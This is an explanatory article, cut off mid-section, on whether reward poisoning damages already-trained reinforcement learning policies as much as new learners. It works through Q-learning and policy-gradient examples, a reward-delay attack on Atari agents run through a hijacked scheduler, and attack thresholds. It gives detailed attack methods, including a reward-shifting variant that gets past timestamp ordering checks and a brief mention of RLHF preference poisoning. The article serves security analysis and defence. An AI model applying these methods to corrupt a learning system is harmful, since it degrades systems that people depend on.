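# Whether corrupting rewards degrades an already-trained reinforcement learning policy as effectively as attacking it during training

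## How does attacking a trained policy differ from poisoning a new learner?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called a policy. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train agents to play video games and Go, control robots and recommend products, and more recently to improve language models.

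A reinforcement learning agent's only guide to good behaviour is its reward, so anyone who can tamper with the rewards can change what it learns. Reward poisoning means changing, delaying or dropping rewards so that the agent learns something worse, or something the attacker wants. In most research, the attack starts at the first step of training, before the agent has learned anything. But many systems keep learning after they have become good at their task, and an attack may begin only then. Whether a late attack does as much damage as an early one depends first of all on how rewards change the policy.

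### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes a state, such as its position in a corridor or the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its policy.

One widely used algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a Q-value for every pair of state and action: an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state. Later rewards count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them once for every step of waiting. After each step the algorithm moves one Q-value a little way towards what has just happened:

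new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The "max" picks the highest Q-value in the next state, and the learning rate α scales the update. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, describe the attack as a single change to this formula, in which the attacker adds a number δ to r.

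Suppose a trained robot in a corridor has a Q-value of 10 for "right" and 6 for "left", with a learning rate α = 0.1 and a discount factor γ = 0.9. Going right earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose best action is also worth 10. The update target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate stays at 10. If an attacker changes the reward from 1 to −9, the target becomes −9 + 9 = 0, and the new Q-value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot still prefers "right" in this state, though the gap between the two Q-values has shrunk from 4 to 3.

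If a robot whose Q-values are all zero receives the same false reward, its estimate for "right" becomes 0.1 × (−9) = −0.9. It now prefers "left", which is still at zero, whereas the trained robot's preference did not change. The attacker has achieved less than this comparison suggests, because the new learner had no real preference before the attack.

Exploration also matters to an attacker because the formula changes only the Q-value of the action just taken. Zhang and colleagues study an agent that takes a random action with probability ε, its exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. With two actions and ε = 0.1, a robot trained to go right does so 95% of the time. An attacker who wants "left" to look attractive has few chances to reward it, and may do better to lower the Q-value of "right". The exploration rate may also differ between a new agent and a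 trained one. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) explains that the original deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, explores less and less as training goes on. States share parameters in a neural network, so a false reward in one state can also shift the estimates in others.

Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) gives both update rules. In the policy-gradient rule, the size and direction of each step depend on Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from the state under its present policy. Actions become more probable when they turn out better than expected and less probable when they turn out worse. A false reward that makes a good action look worse than average therefore lowers its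 probability at once, if only slightly, whereas the Q-learning robot's behavior doesn't change until its estimated value for "left" exceeds that for "right". The families also differ in how long they keep a false reward. According to Behzadan and Munir, policy-gradient agents typically discard each batch of experience after using it, while a deep Q-network stores its experience and trains on random samples of it, so one corrupted reward can affect many updates.

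### Three situations that are easy to confuse

When an attacker poisons a new learner, the false rewards start at the beginning of training, so the agent forms its first estimates from a mix of true and false rewards. When an attacker targets a trained policy, the false rewards start only after the agent has learned to perform well from correct ones, while the learning algorithm is still running.

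A fixed policy is one whose parameters nobody updates any more. False rewards cannot alter those parameters, and the reason is mechanical. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the new parameters as the output of a learning algorithm that takes in the old parameters, the agent's internal state, its action and the reward. Switch off the algorithm and the reward has no path to the parameters. Nor does a Q-learning agent consult the reward when it acts: it looks up the Q-values for the state in front of it and takes the highest. (Some policies do take past rewards as an input and adapt to them with fixed parameters, the case that *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) examines.)

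An attacker can still deceive an ordinary fixed policy about the state. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) gives the example of an agent that plays the video game Pong. The attacker alters a few pixels of the screen and the agent makes a bad move, but the policy itself does not change. Once the altered pixels are gone, the agent plays well again. Reward poisoning damages the policy's parameters, and the damage lasts until further training removes it. Attacks on observations have received far more attention; in their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find relatively few attacks aimed at rewards.

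The usual classifications have no separate category for a trained policy that is still learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides attacks on machine learning into those at the training stage and those at the deployment stage, when the model "is already trained". The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists data poisoning only under training time, and also classes harmful fine-tuning as a training-time attack, though it by definition starts from an existing model. This grouping is reasonable for classification, but it puts new learners and already-trained models, which are rather different targets, under one heading. A reader who sees that "training-time" poisoning works may not notice that the learner in the experiment started from scratch.

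*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that attackers cannot always interfere with training, and treats deployed systems as arguably the easier target. For a system that learns while in use, the two stages are the same stage. Training continues after a policy is good in at least these settings:

- Fine-tuning. Developers take a capable model and train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's choices between pairs of answers supply the training signal, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) concerns an attacker who corrupts those choices.
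- Continual learning, where a controller keeps adapting because its surroundings change. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), on wireless networks, describes an attacker who waits until the agent's estimated Q-value passes a threshold and then flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it. Against a new learner such an attacker would sit idle at first; a trained policy is a target from the first step.
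- Learning from users. Zhang and colleagues mention recommendation systems that treat clicks and purchases as rewards. They also imagine a chatbot that pays a compliment and reads the user's mood in the reply: a hostile user answers angrily, and the chatbot records a penalty for a harmless remark.

### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

Reward-poisoning experiments assume such different attackers that their results are hard to compare unless those assumptions are stated. NIST calls an attacker white-box if they have full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have little or none, and gray-box if they are somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who sees the agent's Q-values at every step and can choose each false reward based on them. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume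 a black-box attacker, who sees each state, action and reward but knows neither the learning algorithm nor the rules of the environment.

According to Behzadan and Munir, an attacker might alter the environment, the agent's sensors, its rewards, its stored experience, or the actuators that carry out its actions. Most studies of reward attacks let the attacker change the reward's value, but *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) allows only changes to its timing. The attacker has taken over the software that schedules computations and can deliver a reward late or drop it, but cannot rewrite it. The study tested both new and already trained Atari agents.

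The papers also differ in how they measure the attack budget, meaning how many rewards the attacker may change and by how much. Zhang and colleagues cap the change at any single step. Xu and colleagues count the corrupted steps and also record the largest change at any step. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, add up the sizes of all the changes. These measures are not interchangeable. Changing 5 rewards by 10 points each and changing 100 rewards by half a point each both total 50 on the last measure, but the two attacks differ twentyfold in both the number of rewards changed and the size of each change.

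Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also prove that, within the class of environments they study, the total reward corruption needed to impose a chosen policy depends on the environment. In some environments it grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, while in others it grows in proportion to that number, even when the learner has no defences. The difficulty of an attack therefore depends partly on the task. The theorem describes very long training runs, so it does not settle whether a learner that starts with a good policy takes more corruption to attack over a short run.

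An untargeted attack aims only to lower performance, so researchers measure it by the reward the agent goes on to collect. A targeted attack aims to produce particular behaviour, such as standing still whenever the ball approaches, so they measure it by how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, compares the agent's actions during training with the target actions. If the chosen situations are rare, a targeted attack can succeed completely while the overall score hardly changes.

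### Four meanings of "as effectively"

Some measures of an attack's success against a new learner don't work for a trained one. Xu and colleagues judge an attack by the best policy the agent finds at any time during training. This suits an agent learning from scratch, because the attacker is trying to keep it from ever finding a good policy. But if the agent starts with a good policy, the best policy of the run is at least as good as that one, so every attack would count as a failure, no matter how bad the agent later became.

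Final performance, measured when the attack or the training ends, avoids that problem, but it doesn't show how long the agent took to reach that level. Behzadan and Munir describe an experiment by Han and colleagues on an agent that defends a computer network. The attacker flipped the signs of up to 5% of the rewards in each training step. This impaired learning, but given enough time the agent still found the best actions. The attack therefore had no effect on final performance, though it could still have harmed anyone relying on the network in the meantime.

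A third measure is how many rewards the attacker has to corrupt, and a fourth is how likely the attack is to be noticed. Wu and colleagues treat effectiveness and stealth as separate requirements, and Xu and colleagues limit the size of their changes to avoid detection. An attack on a trained policy is probably easier to notice, because a sudden drop from a known level of performance stands out more than slow progress in a new learner, which has many possible causes besides an attack.

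A hypothetical example shows how the measures can give different results. Two delivery robots, one new and one trained, use the same learning algorithm and are scored from 0 to 100. With correct rewards, the new robot would improve from 10 to 90 over 10,000 steps, and the trained robot would stay at 90. An attacker can corrupt up to 1,000 of each robot's rewards.

| Measure | New learner | Trained policy | Who is worse off |
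|---|---|---|---|
| Final score after the full attack | 20 | 45 | New learner |
| Points lost in the first 500 steps, compared with correct rewards | 5 | 30 | Trained policy |
| False rewards needed for a final score below 50 | 300 | 900 | New learner |
| Chance that the operator notices within 500 steps | 5% | 80% | New learner |

On these figures, the trained robot ends up performing better than the new learner, and the attacker needs three times as many false rewards and is far more likely to trigger an alarm. But the attack on the trained robot does much more harm in the first hours, because the robot had 90 points to lose and people were relying on its performance. The same experiment could therefore fairly be reported as showing that trained policies resist poisoning better or that they collapse faster.

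The loss in the second row depends on the baseline used. The loss is 45 points when measured from the policy's starting level, since the trained robot began at 90 and ended at 45. It can also be measured against a clean continuation, a control run in which the same trained policy keeps training on correct rewards for the same number of steps. In the example, the clean run stays at 90, so the two methods agree. If the clean run had climbed to 95, the loss due to the attack would have been 50 points. If it had slipped to 80 through ordinary instability, the attack would have caused only 35 of the 45 points lost.

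The new learner's starting score is not a useful baseline for measuring the damage. The poisoned robot rose from 10 to 20, but it would have reached 90 with correct rewards, so the attack lowered its final score by 70 points. A fair comparison between the two victims therefore needs a run with correct rewards for each. Without that run, a graph of a trained policy's score falling under attack does not show how much of the drop is due to the false rewards and how much to continued training.

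## What happened when trained Atari agents received mistimed rewards?

The reward-delay study by Sarkar and colleagues is the most direct test of a late attack. In their experiments, the agent receives only rewards it earned within the last few steps, but they often arrive at the wrong moment, so the agent credits them to the wrong actions.

### How the attack works

An Atari game provides its score directly, but a robot or a car usually has to compute its reward. A car learning to stay in its lane, for example, calculates its distance from the lane's centre using camera and position data, and this calculation competes with many other tasks for the car's processor. The attacker controls the scheduler, which decides when each task runs. Sarkar and colleagues consider this realistic because ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, lets users replace the scheduler with few security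 checks. The attacker can also read the learner's memory, for instance through a side channel, where traces such as the processor's cache use leak information. Writing to that memory would be much harder because operating systems keep programs apart.

The attacker keeps a store of recent true rewards, and each training step runs as follows:

1. The agent observes a state, takes an action and earns a reward.
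2. The attacker intercepts the reward and puts it in the store.
3. The attacker picks one reward from the store, which may be the new one or an older one, and releases it.
4. The agent records the released reward as the result of the action it has just taken, and later trains on that record.
5. The attacker removes the released reward from the store and throws away any reward that has been there longer than the time limit.

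In most of the experiments, the limit is 8 steps. In *At Human Speed* (2018), a study of Atari agents with slowed reactions, the agents choose an action every four frames and 5 steps last a third of a second. At that pace, 8 steps take a little over half a second. If an agent chooses an action on every frame, they take about an eighth of a second. The attack budget lets the attacker mistime the reward at every step of training, so the experiments test constant interference and do not show how little of it would be enough.

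To choose which reward to release, Sarkar and colleagues train a second deep Q-network. It takes in the learner's latest state, action and reward, the contents of the store and the learner's current Q-values. Ideally this network would earn its own reward for making the learner's final policy as bad as possible. But nobody knows how bad the final policy is until training ends, which is too late to guide each choice along the way. The attacker therefore works towards a substitute objective that it can compute at every step:

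attacker's reward = − Σ p(a) × Q_old(s, a)

Q_old is the learner's Q-values before the update, and the sum runs over all actions. To get the probabilities p(a), the attacker computes the Q-values the learner would have after training on the released reward, then applies the softmax function, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher Q-values.

Suppose the learner has a Q-value of 2 for "up" and 0 for "down". If a released reward would leave these values unchanged, the softmax gives "up" a probability of 0.88, and the attacker's reward is −(0.88 × 2) = −1.76. If a different reward would lower the Q-value of "up" to 0, each action gets a probability of 0.5, and the attacker's reward is −(0.5 × 2) = −1. The attacker gets a higher reward in the second case because the action the learner used to rate highly now has a lower probability.

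This objective seems better suited to a trained victim than to a new one. A trained network's Q-values are mostly right, so pushing the network away from them does harm, whereas a new learner's Q-values are close to arbitrary, so pushing it away from them could even help. The attacker's forecast is also only approximate, because the attacker predicts the effect of an update on the latest released rewards, while the learner trains on random samples from its stored experience.

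Sarkar and colleagues compare the learned attacker with two much simpler ones. The random attacker releases a randomly chosen stored reward at each step, and the fixed-delay attacker releases every reward 8 steps late. Neither needs to read the learner's memory or train its own network.

### New learners learned almost nothing

The attacked agent is a deep Q-network with two common refinements. It is a double network, which picks the best next action with one set of parameters and estimates that action's value with another, because using one set for both tends to produce estimates that are too high. It also has a duelling design, which estimates how good a state is separately from how much better each action is than the others.

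Sarkar and colleagues trained the agent on two games. In Pong, a player scores a point when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 wins. The agent's total reward is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. In Breakout, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks and earns points for each brick. After every training game, the researchers measured the agent's total reward in separate test games.

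With correct rewards, the new learners became good at both games. Under attack, they scored near −21 in Pong, losing almost every point, and near 0 in Breakout, hitting almost no bricks. The random and fixed-delay attacks did about as much damage as the learned attack. Doubling the maximum delay from 8 steps to 16 made the attack only very slightly stronger.

The lowest possible score in Pong is −21, and an agent that presses buttons at random scores close to it. Once an 8-step delay has brought the score down to that level, a longer delay or a cleverer attack can barely lower it further. These results therefore don't establish that the choice of attack or the length of the delay hardly matters. Any differences between the attacks would show up more clearly with shorter delays, or if the attacker could mistime only some of the rewards.

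### Trained networks got worse too

Sarkar and colleagues then ran the untargeted attack on pretrained networks, which continued training with mistimed rewards. They report that in both games the reward "decays exponentially as training progresses". The naive attacks again reduced the reward as effectively as the learned attack.

The second finding shows that the attack does not depend on its strongest assumption, because an attacker who releases rewards at random does not need to know the learner's Q-values, its algorithm or even its task. The finding also shows that the substitute objective gained the attacker little, even against victims for which it seems well suited. One possible reason is that the attacking network trains alongside its victim. If the network started untrained in this experiment too, its early choices were little better than random, and the victim may have lost most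 of its ability before the attacker learned to do better.

The study does not establish that scores fell "exponentially" in the precise sense, which means losing the same fraction of what remains in every equal stretch of time. A Pong score that falls below zero cannot decline in this way, though its distance from the minimum of −21 can. If an agent started at 20, which is 41 points above the minimum, and this distance halved every 100 games, its score would be about 0 after 100 games, −11 after 200 and −16 after 300. The decline would still be exponential if the distance halved every 10,000 games, but an operator would have far longer to notice it.

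Sarkar and colleagues do not fit a curve to the decline or report its rate, and the text gives no starting or final scores for the pretrained networks. Any score that sinks to a minimum has to level off, and a rapid fall that levels off looks roughly exponential to the eye. The way Q-learning works does not imply an exponential decline in score either. False rewards can shrink value estimates by a constant fraction at each update, but the score could hold steady until the order of the Q-values changes, and then collapse. The safest reading of the claim is that performance fell a great deal, and faster at first than later.

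Several other details would help in judging the result:

- The study does not say how many times the researchers repeated each experiment with different random seeds, the starting numbers that control chance events in training. Results in deep reinforcement learning can vary a lot from seed to seed.
- It reports no clean continuation.
- It does not give the pretrained networks' exploration rate. If the rate went back up when training resumed, the agents would have taken more random actions and gathered worse experience.
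- It does not say whether the networks kept their stored experience from before the attack. A large stock of correct records would have softened the first false rewards, whereas an empty store would have filled with false ones from the start.

The basic finding probably holds despite the lack of repeated runs, because performance fell in two games and under several different attacks. The size of the effect is less certain, because no trained agent continued training with correct rewards for comparison. Ordinary training worked well in both games, so correct rewards seem unlikely to have caused a similar collapse, but part of the decline could have had other causes.

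The biggest gap in the study's comparison of pretrained networks with new learners is that it reports them in separate graphs, with no common measure of how much performance each lost or how quickly. If the pretrained networks ended near the minimum score, the attacks were equally effective by final performance. The attacks could still have differed greatly in how many false rewards they needed, but the study did not vary that number for either group. It also did not test how soon an operator would notice. The results do support its practical conclusion that the timing of rewards matters in every phase of training, because trained networks are clearly not immune.

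### Why misplaced credit harms a good network

In Pong, the reward is 1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 at every other step. Points are rare, so nearly all the rewards in the attacker's store are zeros. Suppose a trained agent plays a winning shot. For simplicity, suppose also that its Q-value for the action when it wins the point is 1, later play is worth 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

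1. The winning action loses its reward. If the attacker picks at random from 8 stored rewards, the correct one comes out only one time in eight, and the agent almost always receives a 0 instead. The Q-value of the winning action drops from 1 to 0.9.
2. An irrelevant action gains a reward. The attacker may release the 1 several steps later, when the ball is already out of play. Whatever the paddle happens to be doing then rises in value from 0 to 0.1.
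3. The error spreads to earlier moves. Q-learning values a move partly by the state it leads to, so once the winning position looks less valuable, so do the moves that prepared it.
4. The order of the actions changes. The gaps between their Q-values shrink, and eventually a misplaced reward or a small estimation error is enough to put a worse action on top.
5. The agent cannot learn from the resulting mistakes. It starts to miss the ball and lose points, but the penalties are mistimed as well. The action that lost the point usually receives a 0, and some innocent action later receives the −1.

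A trained network starts with wide gaps between its Q-values. In normal training, correct rewards maintain these gaps because each point won moves the estimate for the winning action back towards 1. Under attack, the learning algorithm keeps changing the parameters, but mostly without this correction.

The success of the fixed-delay attack is more surprising, because the reward always arrives exactly 8 steps after the agent earned it, and Q-learning is designed to pass value back from later steps to earlier ones. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) points to a likely explanation. Delayed rewards may no longer depend only on the current state and action, so a policy that looks only at the current state may do badly. In Pong, the screen shortly after a point looks much the same whoever won it, apart from the score at the top. If the 1s and −1s arrive then, the network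 may average them out, leaving little difference to pass back to the shots that decided the points.

Delayed rewards do much less harm in some other tasks. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained two algorithms on four simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole and making a four-legged body walk. They delayed every reward by a constant number of steps, up to 100, and ran each algorithm for 30,000 episodes with 5 seeds. Performance did not drop significantly until the delay reached about 100 steps, except in the hardest task, humanoid walking, where it dropped sooner. The review in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise concludes that late rewards usually slow learning but do not usually lower final performance.

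The difference probably comes from the rewards. A walking robot earns similar rewards from step to step, so a reward from 8 steps ago is nearly correct for the present step. In Pong, it is almost always wrong on the few steps that matter. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also used different algorithms, started from untrained agents and had no attacker shuffling or dropping rewards, so their results do not contradict the Atari ones. But they do make it risky to generalise from two games with occasional rewards and one family of algorithms. A trained walking robot might well tolerate the delay that ruins a trained Pong agent's play.

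### Keeping rewards in order did not stop the attack

The simplest defence against a compromised scheduler is to attach a secure time stamp to each reward and reject any reward older than the previous one. This stops the attacker from reordering rewards, but not from delaying or dropping them. Sarkar and colleagues call this more limited attack a reward-shifting attack and test how much harm it can do.

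In this version, the attacker waits until the store contains 8 rewards, discards some of the oldest and releases the rest in their original order. The time stamps still increase, so the rewards pass the check. But the learner matches rewards to its steps in the order they arrive, so if the attacker discards rewards 1 to 3, the learner may match the reward for action 4 to action 1. The attacking network chooses only how many rewards to discard, and another version of the attack picks this number at random.

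New agents again failed to learn. They scored about −20 in Pong, hardly better than without the defence, and still scored far below the level reached by normal training in Breakout. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the learned attack was noticeably more harmful than the random one, and the gap grew during training. This was apparently because the attacker had fewer ways to interfere, so choosing well mattered more.

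The pretrained networks did no better. Sarkar and colleagues report that the networks' reward "drops exponentially" under learned shifting, and that even random shifting was highly capable of reducing it. The claim of exponential decline has the same weaknesses as before, but the results show clearly enough that checking the order of rewards does not protect a trained network.

This defence does not use all the information in the time stamps. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes delays of known length from anonymous ones, where the learner cannot tell which step's action to credit for a reward. A learner that only checks the order of its rewards treats the delay as anonymous, even though each reward carries its time of origin. If it also recorded the time of each action, it could match every reward to the right action, however late the reward came. The attacker could then only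 drop rewards, and the gaps would be easy to see. Sarkar and colleagues did not test this stronger defence, so their experiment shows only that one way of using time stamps fails.

A learner that matched rewards to actions by their time stamps would be vulnerable to an attacker who disturbed the clocks. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar attack on a car's sensor data, not on rewards, which makes readings from different moments appear to belong together. Sarkar and colleagues expect that keeping states and rewards synchronised will often require hardware support. They also raise the possibility of learning algorithms that depend less on exact timing.

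### Targeted attacks and later work

Sarkar and colleagues also tried to make agents learn a particular behaviour, staying still. They counted success only in target states, where a well-trained network would have moved, because staying still elsewhere would not show that the attack had worked. They changed the attacking network's objective, rewarding it whenever its choice moved the learner's preferences closer to staying still. They also tested a simple rule under which the attacker released the largest stored reward in a target state if the learner currently preferred to stay still, and the smallest if it preferred to move. In all other states, the attacker released a random reward.

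Both methods produced the target behaviour considerably more often than the random and fixed-delay attacks. The learned attack improved with training, while the success of the naive attacks stayed flat or, in Pong, fell slightly. Changing the maximum delay made no difference. When the attacker had to keep the rewards in order, the learned attack still beat random shifting, by a margin that grew with training. Naive attacks are therefore enough to ruin a policy, but making it adopt a target behaviour takes a more carefully designed attack.

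All the targeted attacks reported in the study began with untrained agents. Whether mistimed rewards could teach a trained agent a bad habit chosen by the attacker remains untested.

Sarkar and colleagues presented the study at GameSec 2022, a conference on game theory and security, and no replication of the pretrained experiments appears to have followed. Later work on timing has mostly moved to other targets. For example, *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) delays tool responses to language-model agents, which can change a decision but involves no rewards or training. The survey by Wu and colleagues discusses the Atari study and reports a 75% success rate for its targeted attack, a figure that does not appear in the study's text. The survey's summary covers the damage to learning and the weakness of time stamps but omits the pretrained networks.

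## How many false rewards overturn a learned policy?

In Sarkar and colleagues' Atari experiments, the attacker could change the timing of every reward, so the results do not show how few false rewards would have been enough to overturn the policy. A task small enough to work out by hand gives a first answer, which depends mainly on how quickly new experience replaces old in the learner.

### One task and three learners

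An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, whose true rewards are 1 and 0. Each choice is a complete episode, so there are no later rewards to discount. Once the agent has learned to prefer A, an attacker starts flipping the sign of A's reward, so the agent receives −1 instead of 1.

Take first a Q-learning agent with a constant learning rate of 0.1. Its Q-value for A is 1 when the attack begins, and each false reward moves it a tenth of the way towards −1. After n false rewards:

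Q(A) = −1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ

A's value is still 0.06 after six false rewards. The seventh lowers it to −0.04, and the agent begins to prefer B. A new agent, whose Q-values both start at 0, prefers B after a single false reward. Training has therefore raised the number of false rewards needed from one to seven, and more training would not raise it further because A's value cannot exceed 1. The learning rate matters more. The attacker needs 69 false rewards at a learning rate of 0.01, but only two at 0.5.

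A second agent averages all the rewards it has received from A. After N clean rewards and M false ones, its estimate is (N − M)/(N + M), which is negative only if M is larger than N. After 1,000 clean rewards, it takes 1,001 false ones to make the agent prefer B.

A third agent uses a policy gradient. It has no Q-values to reverse and instead adjusts p, its probability of choosing A. Suppose that it has one parameter, the log-odds θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at even odds and about 4.6 at 99%. If the agent follows the gradient of its average reward exactly, with a step size of 1, the flipped rewards change θ at this rate:

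dθ/dt = −p(1 − p)

At even odds the rate is −0.25, but at 99% it is only −0.0099. An agent that picks A 99% of the time now averages −0.99, so A's reward of −1 looks only 0.01 worse than usual. Adding up the time it takes to fall from θ to even odds gives:

time = 2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)

This comes to about 108 units from 99% confidence and 13 from 90%, where units are the number of updates multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 0.1, 108 units would be about 1,080 updates, each of which might average many rewards. The figures also depend on how the policy stores its preferences. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyses the usual form, in which every action has its own parameter. A's parameter then falls while B's rises, which halves the times to about 54 and 6.6 units.

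Flipped rewards push θ down at the same speed that correct rewards would push it up, so this agent takes as long to unlearn its policy as it took to learn it. The table compares the three agents after different amounts of clean training. It counts rewards from A for the first two agents and units of training time for the third.

| Clean training before the attack | Constant learning rate of 0.1 | Plain averaging | Policy gradient |
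|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Tips at once |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 7 | 101 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 1,001 | 1,000 |

Training on clean rewards protects the second and third agents in proportion to its length, but hardly protects the first. A deep Q-network probably falls in between, because it usually learns at a roughly constant rate but keeps learning from the clean rewards in its stored experience until new records replace them.

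These numbers assume that the attacker can flip a reward but not make it any larger. Without that limit, one reward slightly below −9 would overturn the first agent's preference. The averaging agent with 1,000 clean rewards would need one below −1,000, which a simple check on the range of rewards would catch. The numbers also assume that the attacker flips every reward from A. If it flips a share f of them, the average reward is 1 − 2f and stays positive until more than half are false. (For a verifier that makes both kinds of error at rate f, 1 − 2f is also Youden's index, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong ones.)

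### Why performance can drop suddenly

Under attack, the first agent's Q-value for A falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.62, 0.46, 0.31, 0.18, 0.06 and then −0.04. If its exploration rate is 0.1, it picks A 95% of the time until the seventh false reward and 5% of the time afterwards. Its average true reward drops from 0.95 to 0.05 in that one update, although the Q-value moves by only 0.11. An operator watching the Q-values could notice the attack after the first or second false reward, but the average true reward would not change until the seventh.

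The policy-gradient agent has no such switch, but its decline is almost as abrupt. It takes 95 units to fall from 99% to 90%, 13 more to reach 50%, and another 13 to reach 10%.

When there are many states, the policy's choices flip at different times in different states, so the average changes gradually. The score can still fall steeply if the task needs a long run of correct decisions. If 5% of decisions have flipped and a task needs 20 correct ones in a row, the agent completes it only 36% of the time.

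Real networks also change their preferred actions more easily than the worked example suggests. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a deep Q-network's preferred action changes during ordinary Atari training. A single update changed it in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates such a change would take, and their median guess was 1,000. Even late in training on Pong, when the score had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Most of these changes do little harm, since the score holds up. But they were less common when the gap between the best and second-best Q-values was wider. False rewards may therefore do damage just by narrowing this gap, because ordinary training noise can then reverse the preference.

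With three or more actions, the speed of a policy gradient depends on how the policy divides the probability left over from its most likely action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with no attacker. Three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts out choosing the worst one 94% of the time. If the best action starts at 5% and the middle one at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations. With those two probabilities swapped, it needs more than 7,000 iterations.

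A learner cannot distinguish a good policy under false rewards from a bad policy under true ones, so attacks should show the same variation. The two-action formula is therefore not a general estimate. Mei and Osband's algorithm, which gives less weight to evidence from rare actions that turn out badly, escapes confident wrong policies much faster. It would presumably also let an attacker overturn a confident correct policy faster, though they did not test this.

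### What limits an attacker in the long run

So far the attacker could change a reward by 2 points, twice the difference between the two actions. Zhang and colleagues ask what happens if no reward may change by more than Δ, however long the attack lasts and however cleverly the attacker chooses each change. Write Q* for the correct Q-values, those of the best policy under true rewards. Their first theorem shows that the learner's Q-values eventually stay within this range:

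Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

The width comes from adding up the largest possible changes in reward. An extra Δ at every step adds Δ now, γΔ one step later, γ²Δ after that, and so on, for a total of Δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total is 10Δ.

The proof compares the real learner with two imaginary ones that go through the same states and actions. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other always receives the true reward minus Δ. All three start from the same Q-values, and at every update the real learner's values stay between those of the other two. The imaginary learners' rewards follow a fixed rule, so by the standard theory of Q-learning, their Q-values converge to the upper and lower ends of the range from any starting values.

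A new learner and a well-trained one therefore end up within the same bounds, whatever their initial Q-values. Prior training changes only how long they take to get there. That time may still be very long. After a million clean rewards, for example, it takes more than a million false ones to overturn the averaging agent's policy.

The theorem assumes that the learner stores a finite table of Q-values and continues to try every action in every state indefinitely. It also assumes that the learning rates shrink over time, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Plain averaging meets this condition, but a constant rate of 0.1 does not. An agent that has stopped exploring after training violates the exploration assumption, since it may never again try the action that the attacker wants to promote.

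Two thresholds follow. Under attack, the best action's value can fall by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and a rival's can rise by at most the same amount. Their order is safe if the gap between them is more than twice that, which gives the safety threshold:

Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state) / 2

If Δ is below Δ₁, the learner eventually settles on the correct policy despite the attack. The other threshold tells an attacker when success is certain:

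Δ₃ = (1 + γ) × (largest gap that the attacker must reverse) / 2

If Δ is above Δ₃, the attacker can impose its target policy on all but a finite number of steps. It raises the values of the target actions in a copy of the Q-table, lowers those of their rivals, and then calculates the false rewards that would make the new table correct.

In the two-action task, where γ is 0 and the gap is 1, both thresholds are 0.5. An attacker who can shift rewards by up to 0.4 can lower A's reward to 0.6 and raise B's to 0.4, but A still has the higher reward. If γ is 0.9 and the gap stays at 1, Δ₁ drops to 0.05 and Δ₃ rises to 0.95. For attack limits between these two values, the formulas don't determine whether the attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues suggest a defence based on Δ₁, which is to design the true rewards so that good actions are better than bad ones by a wide margin.

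### Fixed and adaptive attacks in a corridor

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a corridor of four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward and reaching the goal adds 1, so the best policy is always to go right. The attacker wants the agent to go left into the wall from the leftmost position. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right from there is worth about 0.385 and hitting the wall about 0.247. The gap of 0.139 gives a safety threshold of 0.0069 and a feasibility threshold of 0.132.

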